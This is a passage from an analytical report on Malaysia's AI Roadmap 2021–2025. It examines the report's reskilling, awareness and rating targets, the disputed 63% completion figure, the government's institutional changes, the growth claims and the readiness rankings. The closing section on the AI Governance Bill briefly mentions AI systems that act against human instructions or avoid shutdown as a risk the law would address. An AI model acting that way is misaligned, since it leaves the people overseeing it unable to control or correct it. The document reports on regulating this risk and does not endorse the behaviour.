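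The target for educators is 87,500 people "with AI competency". MOSTI does not set a test or a minimum amount of training for competency, so a ministry could reach the number by counting everyone who logged in to the platform.

### Reskilling through AI-RUS

The AI Reskilling and Upskilling System (AI-RUS) was to bring all AI retraining onto one website, beginning with workers in the sectors AI was most likely to disrupt. They would study at their own pace, then use a job-matching service and get help from mentors. A national directory of AI experts would record their progress. Small-business managers would have their own course. Trainers would teach the same material in on-site classes to technicians and skilled labourers without access to the website.

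The platform's targets were hard to reconcile. Only 5,000 of the 500,000 registered employees, or 1%, needed to be active in a given month. With that many active at a time, 50,000 workers could complete the courses only in about ten successive groups, each with six months at most, even if the site had opened on the first day of 2021. For the technicians' classes, MOSTI wanted trainers with credentials from the educators' platform, which was not due to start until 2023–2024. That left about three years to train 133,000 people.

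"Reskilled" could mean that someone finished a course, passed a test or moved into a new job. The plan has no target for the number of people who find work through its job-matching service, which would have been the most useful figure.

AI-RUS also overlapped with the Economic Planning Unit's plans. The Blueprint made the human resources ministry responsible for turning an existing portal, MYFutureJobs, into the single platform for retraining by 2030. The ministry was also a lead agency for AI-RUS, but MOSTI does not explain how the two sites would work together. The ministry could have achieved much of the purpose of AI-RUS by putting AI courses on MYFutureJobs instead, but it would then have missed every registration target.

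The need for retraining was probably far larger than these numbers. The Asia Society cites a 2017 study that estimated automation could put 54% of jobs in Malaysia's main economic sectors at high risk over 20 years. It argued that retraining should cover social, emotional and linguistic skills as well as digital ones, because jobs that depend on them would give workers more options. AI-RUS had no courses in these non-digital skills.

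### Bringing people back, and in

Strategy 4 aimed to bring 10,000 people back to work, one of its few targets that measure a result. The target covers people with AI-related skills who had retired or left work for personal reasons. Most of them were women, according to MOSTI, so the programme included childcare and remote working. Retired public servants could also return. MOSTI does not estimate how many such people there were. The target is about 15 times the 668 AI staff that the survey's respondents employed in 2021, so it seems very optimistic unless the ministries used a much looser definition of talent. They may have, since MOSTI also wanted to turn unemployed people into new AI talent.

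The visa, which has an odder design, was for renowned foreign experts, Malaysian experts living abroad and sought-after Malaysian experts who had stayed in the country. Malaysian citizens do not need a visa to live in Malaysia, so the offer to them would have had to be something else, such as research money or a post. The table lists only the human resources ministry, although the home affairs ministry controls immigration. The target of 100 champions "empowered" does not require any of them to move to Malaysia.

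### Getting the public used to AI

Strategy 5 is called "Acculturating AI", by which MOSTI means getting people used to AI so that they fear it less and use it more. Initiative 5.1 deals with awareness and 5.2 with adoption.

| Initiative | Planned work | Targets | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Awareness | Social media campaign in 2021–2022; podcasts, posts and talk shows from 2023–2024 | 260 podcasts, 260 YouTube items and 260 Twitter items; 100 radio shows; 40 television shows | MDEC, MOSTI |
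| 5.1 | Online publications, with an editorial board | 12 publications | MOSTI, communications ministry, MDEC |
| 5.1 | Awareness programme for officials and executives of state-linked companies from 2021–2022 | 8,000 attendees | MOSTI, higher education ministry, other ministries |
| 5.1 | Roadshows and training for researchers from 2021–2022 | 1,200 attendees; 640 trained researchers | MOSTI, higher education, rural development and federal territories ministries |
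| 5.2 Adoption | AI SCORE rating and incentives for small firms from 2021–2022 | 10,000 representatives of 5,000 firms introduced to AI and the rating; incentives for 2,000 firms; 30 firms with global potential | SME Corp, MDEC, MOSTI, trade and entrepreneurship ministries, cloud companies |
| 5.2 | AI SCORE for public bodies and universities from 2022–2023; national AI awards | One rating portal; five stars for 15 ministries or agencies, 15 executive teams at state-linked companies and 50 universities | MOSTI, MDEC, higher education ministry |

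Every target in 5.1 is an output, such as 260 podcasts. That number is probably based on one podcast a week for five years, but the podcasts were not due to start until 2023, so the agencies would have had to make about five every three weeks. A public opinion poll at the start and another in 2025 would have shown whether the audience had learned anything, but the plan includes neither. MOSTI also justifies the strategy by pointing to large gaps between privileged and underprivileged people in the use of AI, yet none of the targets is for underprivileged people.

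### The AI SCORE rating

AI SCORE was to be a star rating for how far an organisation had adopted AI. The idea probably came from an existing scheme that the roadmap does not mention. SME Corp. Malaysia's *SME Competitiveness Rating for Enhancement (SCORE)* (2015) describes a rating that the agency introduced in 2007, which gives small firms stars on seven criteria, including financial strength and use of technology. Firms with four or five stars get help to enter foreign markets, much as MOSTI planned to support small firms with "global AI potentials". In the older scheme, SME Corp. Malaysia sends a trained auditor to the firm to verify its answers.

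MOSTI does not set out criteria for AI SCORE or say who would check the answers. The five-star targets could be good measures of results if the standard were strict and independent. Under the plan, though, MOSTI would have helped run the rating and also needed 50 five-star universities to meet its own target. By MOSTI's count, only 17 Malaysian universities offered academic programmes in AI in 2021, so an easy rating would have been the quickest way to reach 50.

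### Numbers and dates that disagree

MOSTI gave two different figures for the awareness target in Strategy 5. It expected to train 3,600 officials according to the text, but the table lists 8,000 attendees. The larger number might count people who came more than once, or include the extra attendees whom initiative 5.2 was supposed to bring in. MOSTI does not explain the difference, so a programme with 4,000 attendees would exceed the lower target but reach only half of the higher one. The targets for trained researchers also differ slightly, with 600 in the text and 640 in the table, so a final count of 620 would meet only the lower target.

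The deadlines have similar problems. MOSTI wanted to train the researchers "by 2025", but the officials only towards the end of the third horizon. For awareness work, that horizon is "2025 onwards", so it has no end date. In many tables, the later horizons contain only a note that the activity continues, so there are no milestones to check progress against.

The roadmap's horizons differ between strategies, while the OECD entry uses a single set of dates, so whether a task counts as late can also depend on which dates are used. The baseline for cloud use was due in 2021 according to the roadmap's table, but by the end of 2022 according to the OECD entry. If SME Corp had published it in November 2022, it would have been on time by the OECD's dates and almost a year late by the roadmap's.

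## What was delivered by 2025

The roadmap was already behind schedule when MOSTI launched it in August 2022, because the first-year deadline for AI-Catalyst and its consortia had passed. The delay also affects how to interpret the government's main progress figure, since whether the plan was on schedule depends on the start date used.

### The 63% figure

On 17 October 2024, the MP Ku Abd Rahman Ku Ismail asked in the Dewan Rakyat, the lower house of parliament, how much of the roadmap the government had implemented. The deputy minister of science, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, answered that implementation was 63% complete as of the third quarter of 2024, according to *Malaysia's AI Roadmap 2021-2025 Achieves 63 Pct Completion Milestone* (2024) from the national news agency, Bernama.

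By the end of that quarter, 75% of the plan's five years had passed, so the work looks well behind. Counted from the launch month, it looks on schedule, because 26 of the 41 months to the end of 2025 had passed, which is also 63%. The match may be a coincidence, and both comparisons assume a steady pace of work.

The percentage is hard to interpret. The deputy minister referred to "more than 24 action plans", but the roadmap has 22 initiatives. MOSTI may have split some of them or added new ones. If MOSTI counted finished action plans, 15 out of 24 would give 62.5%. If it averaged the progress of each plan, the average could reach 63% with none of them finished. Either method could give a workshop series the same weight as 11 working AI systems. Nobody outside the government can check the number without the list of action plans and the rule for calling one complete.

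MOSTI does not appear to have published a final figure, though parliamentary records may contain a later one. MyDIGITAL's list of policy documents includes a 2025 progress report on the Blueprint and the 4IR Policy, but no completion report for the AI-Rmap. The official fact sheet for the successor plan, AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026*, does not give a figure either.

Malaysia's own description of the monitoring is also unreliable. The OECD entry, dated April 2026, still lists the AI-CIU as the plan's monitor, but the deputy minister had told parliament that the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee (NBAIC) oversaw the plan. The entry seems to repeat what MOSTI proposed in 2021.

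### From MOSTI to the Ministry of Digital

According to the computer scientist Nurfadhlina Mohd Sharef in *Advancing with AI at the fore*, MOSTI set up the NBAIC to coordinate and monitor the roadmap. The committee therefore took on part of the AI-CIU's job, but it had to divide its attention between AI and blockchain. Neither Nurfadhlina nor Bernama describes the committee settling disputes between ministries, the main power MOSTI had wanted for the AI-CIU.

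The government then created a Ministry of Digital, which marked its second anniversary in December 2025. Five days after the deputy science minister gave parliament the 63% figure, MyDIGITAL Corporation, an agency under the new ministry, announced in *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia's Transformation in AI* (2024) that it would establish a National AI Office (NAIO).

NAIO opened on 12 December 2024. In a press release marking its first 100 days, the National AI Office (2025) listed an action plan for 2026–2030, a regulatory framework and a code of ethics among its seven deliverables. It resembled the central body in the roadmap much more than the NBAIC did, because it was a dedicated office with a national remit. But it belonged to a different ministry and opened about a year before the roadmap ended, and one of its main tasks was to write the next plan.

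Ministers described the roadmap's place in all this in different ways during 2025:

- **February:** the Digital Ministry answered a parliamentary question about emerging technologies by pointing to the Blueprint and NAIO, as reported in Bernama's *RTEDM Outlines Initiatives To Promote Adoption Of Emerging Technologies, Including AI*.
- **June:** the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, presented the AI roadmap as one of his own ministry's three key initiatives, though he acknowledged that MOSTI had developed it. Bernama's *Digital Ministry Outlines Three Key Initiatives to Strengthen Malaysia’s AI Ecosystem* (2025) gives its dates as 2016–2030.
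- **August:** the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said that Malaysia would become a top-20 AI economy by 2030 through the roadmap, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Aims To Be In Top 20 AI Economies By 2030* (2025).

Both ministries could therefore claim the same result. Something the roadmap called for may also have happened for unrelated reasons, so whether it exists and whether the roadmap produced it are separate questions.

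### What became of the commitments

The table pairs each main commitment with the nearest known result. "Unclear" means the official accounts neither confirm the result nor rule it out.

| Commitment | Nearest result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guideline (1.4) | National guidelines from MOSTI, September 2024 | Delivered |
| Code of ethics (1.4) | Voluntary code, 2026 | Delivered by others, after the deadline |
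| AI-CIU (1.1) | NBAIC, then NAIO | Delivered in another form |
| Digital platform (1.2) | MY-AI Portal, 2024 | Delivered in another form |
| Data-sharing guidelines (1.5) | Data Sharing Act 2025 | Delivered by others, as a law |
| Reserved research funds (2.5) | University AI funding in the 2024 and 2025 budgets | Delivered by others |
| Policy sandbox (2.4) | A general technology sandbox that began in 2020 | Unclear |
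| Cloud computing for AI in 80% of small firms (3.1) | National cloud policy; 26% of small firms using AI | Almost certainly missed |
| AI degrees (4.1) | AI faculty at UTM, May 2024 | Courses delivered; graduate numbers unclear |
| AI-RUS (4.2) | Several separate training programmes | Unclear |
| Public awareness (5.1) | AI untuk Rakyat, a national online course | Delivered by others |
| Consortia and use cases (6.1, 6.2) | Related programmes, but no named use case | Unclear |

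### Ethics, data and cloud computing

The clearest deliverable was the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE), which MOSTI published in September 2024 to support the roadmap (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Malaysia issues National Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, 2024). The voluntary guidelines build on the roadmap's seven principles and, according to Mohd Sharef, add consumer protection principles and a list of "dos and don'ts" for organisations adopting AI. MOSTI had planned to distribute the code and guideline in 2023–2024, and AIGE was published within that period.

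NAIO was still working on a code of ethics six months later, so the government evidently did not regard AIGE as that code. OECD's *AI initiatives from Malaysia* dates the resulting Voluntary AI Code of Ethics to 2026 and describes it as non-binding guidance for putting the seven principles into practice. Malaysia got both documents that MOSTI had promised, but the code came after the plan had ended. Because the code is voluntary, each organisation decides whether to apply it, a decision that MOSTI had meant the AI-CIU to make.

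On data, the government went further than the roadmap had asked. MOSTI had planned guidelines and workshops, but parliament passed a law, the Data Sharing Act 2025. In December 2025, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, listed the Act's entry into force and the rollout of a National Cloud Computing Policy among his ministry's achievements, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia positions itself as regional AI frontrunner by 2030*. The Act is good evidence of progress on rules, but weaker evidence of progress towards the roadmap's target of every ministry and agency sharing data, since agencies may still make little use of the law.

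Malaysia missed its target for small firms despite the cloud policy. NAIO's head, Sam Majid, said in The Star's *Four years for AI excellence* (2026) that 69% of micro, small and medium enterprises knew about AI but only 26% had adopted it, mostly because of cost and a lack of expertise. If only 26% used AI at all by April 2026, 80% could not have been using cloud computing for it a few months earlier.

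### Research and the consortia

Mohd Sharef reports that the national budget provided RM20 million for AI at research universities in 2024 and RM50 million in 2025. Together, these sums far exceed the RM25 million the roadmap had planned to reserve. Each university had a speciality, such as medicine at Universiti Malaya and machine translation for Malay at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia. The funding shows that AI research became a higher priority, but not whether MOSTI ever reserved the original RM25 million.

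The sandbox is harder to judge because MOSTI runs one with a similar name, the National Technology and Innovation Sandbox. According to Chang, that programme had supported more than 220 projects and commercialised 77 technologies by August 2025. Those totals cover all kinds of technology and start in 2020, before UTM's team had written the roadmap. A fund for testing new products also does not by itself give AI researchers the special rules that MOSTI had planned.

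Strategy 6 was the centre of the plan, but its results are the least documented. According to Mohd Sharef, the NBAIC used the roadmap to identify national use cases in supply chains, healthcare, education, agriculture and finance. The roadmap already listed 11 selected use cases, none of them in finance, so the committee may have reopened the selection. Neither her chapter nor Bernama's account of the deputy minister's answer mentions a completed use case. Both accounts are brief, and a project could have gone ahead under another name, so the omission is only weak evidence of failure.

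Two later efforts resemble parts of Strategy 6. The Malaysia AI Consortium promotes research collaboration and commercialisation, but it is a general alliance rather than a team building one system. In August 2025, MOSTI's innovation agency MRANTI launched AI Connect, which matches companies' problems with developers and supports pilot projects. AI Connect's role is close to the one planned for AI-Catalyst's office from 2021, but it began four months before the plan ended.

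The National AI Office's largest project in government overlaps with Project 11, the automation of routine public work. The office worked with Google to give AI tools to more than 400,000 civil servants. It cites a National Digital Department finding that officers saved an average of 3.25 hours a week, but does not explain how the department measured this. Even if the saving is real, officials were using a foreign company's general product, while the roadmap's use cases were supposed to help Malaysian companies and universities build their own.

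### Skills and public awareness

In May 2024, UTM opened a government-funded Faculty of Artificial Intelligence, the first in Malaysia devoted solely to the subject, with bachelor's, master's and doctoral programmes. The faculty fits Strategy 4 well, but it opened too late to contribute much to the target of 1,000 graduates by 2025, since few students who began a bachelor's degree there in 2024 could have finished in time.

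The prime minister launched the online course AI untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People") on 16 January 2024. More than a million Malaysians completed it in under six months, according to MyDIGITAL's *One Million Malaysians Successfully Complete ‘AI Untuk Rakyat’ Self-learning Online Programme*, far above the roadmap's largest attendance target for awareness work, which was 8,000. MyDIGITAL attributes the result to national enthusiasm, although the Public Service Department also made sure all its staff finished the course.

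MOSTI deserves little credit for this success. MyDIGITAL Corporation ran the course with Intel, and MOSTI only offered free admission to the National Science Centre to people who earned a badge. The course taught basic awareness, so its million graduates do not count towards the roadmap's targets for specialists or retrained workers.

MOSTI did have its own training site. OECD's *MY-AI Portal* describes a service from 2024, run by the ministry's research agency MIMOS, that offers high-performance computing, training programmes and feedback channels. The service covers some of what MOSTI wanted from the digital platform and AI-RUS. But AI-RUS was supposed to bring all AI retraining together, and in the roadmap's final year the government still described such programmes as fragmented and insufficient in its economic outlook report, according to TechNode Global.

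The shortage of specialists remained severe. Sam Majid said Malaysia had about 3,000 AI professionals and needed 30,000. The roadmap had aimed to bring 10,000 people back to work, more than three times the number of AI professionals in the country.

### Testing the growth target

MOSTI based the roadmap's largest promise, a 30% boost to economic growth from AI, on a 2018 simulation with McKinsey data. The simulation put Malaysia's baseline growth at about 4.4% a year and added 1.2 percentage points for AI. Going from 4.4% to 5.6% raises the growth rate by about 27%, which MOSTI rounded up to 30%.

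The effect on the size of the economy is much smaller. After five years of 4.4% growth, GDP would be 24.0% larger than at the start. At 5.6%, it would be 31.3% larger. AI would therefore have made the economy about 5.9% larger than it would otherwise have been (1.313 ÷ 1.240 ≈ 1.059). At that pace, a 30% gain would take about 23 years.

Official statements have blurred this difference. In October 2024, the deputy minister told parliament that AI was expected to generate "a 30 per cent increase" in GDP estimates. Taken literally, that is about five times the five-year increase implied by the roadmap's figures. In August 2025, Chang put the contribution at more than RM60 billion, but Bernama's report does not specify whether that was for one year or several. The successor plan's fact sheet equates 1.2 points of growth with about RM20 billion, so RM60 billion would be roughly 3.6% of GDP.

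Malaysia's growth figures cannot show whether the target was met. The economy was recovering from the pandemic for part of the period, and testing this would require estimating how fast it would have grown without AI. The deputy minister told parliament that AI's specific contribution was hard to determine because so many industries use it. In Bernama's account, he did not cite any of the yearly assessments that MOSTI had proposed.

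### What the rankings can show

The deputy minister instead cited the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Malaysia had risen from 29th in 2022 to 23rd in 2023, which he attributed to the gradual implementation of AI initiatives.

| Edition | Malaysia's rank |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 |
| 2022 | 29 |
| 2023 | 23 |
| 2024 | 24 |

The 2020 rank comes from the roadmap, and the 2024 rank from Gobind's remarks in The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). Malaysia gained four places between 2020, the year before the plan began, and 2024, its fourth year. It slipped one place in 2024 even though agencies were still carrying out the plan, so the deputy minister's explanation for the earlier rise does not fit that year well.

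A rank also depends on what other countries do, and readiness is different from use. According to the economic outlook report, Malaysia's strengths in the index were vision, governance, ethics and digital capacity. Writing a strategy and opening an AI office can help a country's scores for vision and governance even if no company changes how it works. The ranking is reasonable evidence that Malaysia built institutions, but it doesn't show whether the consortia produced anything or whether AI raised GDP. Malaysia did less well in Stanford University's index, where it ranked 26th out of 36 countries in 2023.

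### The gaps that remained

The government accepted much of the outside criticism. The networking company Cisco found in 2024 that Malaysian companies had limited ability to make full use of AI. In its economic outlook report, the government agreed and called adoption "modest". It listed weak rural internet access, poorly integrated data, a lack of AI platforms suited to small firms, and uncertainty about returns on investment as obstacles. According to TechNode Global's account of the report, the government's response included more rural broadband, national supercomputers, AI-ready datasets and a larger role for NAIO.

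Poor coordination was another common complaint, and NAIO was in effect the government's response. In July 2026, the government replaced NAIO with a permanent corporation, AI Malaysia Berhad, also under the Ministry of Digital. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* reports that at the launch, Gobind contrasted a new "whole-of-nation approach" with the previous whole-of-government one. MOSTI had called for a "whole-of-nation approach" in the roadmap five years earlier.

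The prime minister unveiled the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030 at the same event, almost seven months after the AI-Rmap expired. The National AI Office (NAIO) had circulated a draft, *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, in late 2025. The draft warned that without an updated roadmap Malaysia risked losing talent and AI-related foreign investment. It looks at what competitors are doing but does not review what the AI-Rmap achieved. It proposes a secretariat with real authority and a dashboard of performance indicators, which would have made the first plan much easier to manage and audit.

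Several of the new targets resemble the old ones. Those in the fact sheet include 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, the upper end of which equals MOSTI's figure from 2021. They also include a top 20 ranking in AI readiness by 2028 and a top 10 ranking by 2030. NAIO's head has described plans to retrain 700,000 workers, subsidise AI tools for small firms, and create "AI Growth Zones" that match industry's problems with researchers, much as AI-Catalyst was supposed to do.

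### The AI Governance Bill

The roadmap called for a review of existing laws in 2021–2022, but Malaysia still had no law specifically on AI when the roadmap period ended in 2025. The Ministry of Digital has since drafted an AI Governance Bill, which would regulate AI systems throughout their lifecycle and cover developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026).

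In April 2026, NAIO's head expected the AI Governance Bill to be presented to parliament within the year. By September, Gobind was allowing for a delay until early 2027, as reported in The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026), and in October early 2027 became the expected date.

The AI governance Bill would subject high-risk systems to stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Later that month, Gobind said the Bill would also deal with AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down (Astro Awani, *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). The roadmap's seven principles had covered reliability and control only in general terms.

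On 24 November 2026, he told parliament that the Bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could find patterns of harm and adjust its safeguards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) adds that the ministry was working on mandatory responses to risks such as children's emotional dependence on chatbots. A new AI Safety Institute under AI Malaysia would test systems and develop safety standards. If the Bill reaches parliament in early 2027, it will do so more than a year after the AI-Rmap ended.
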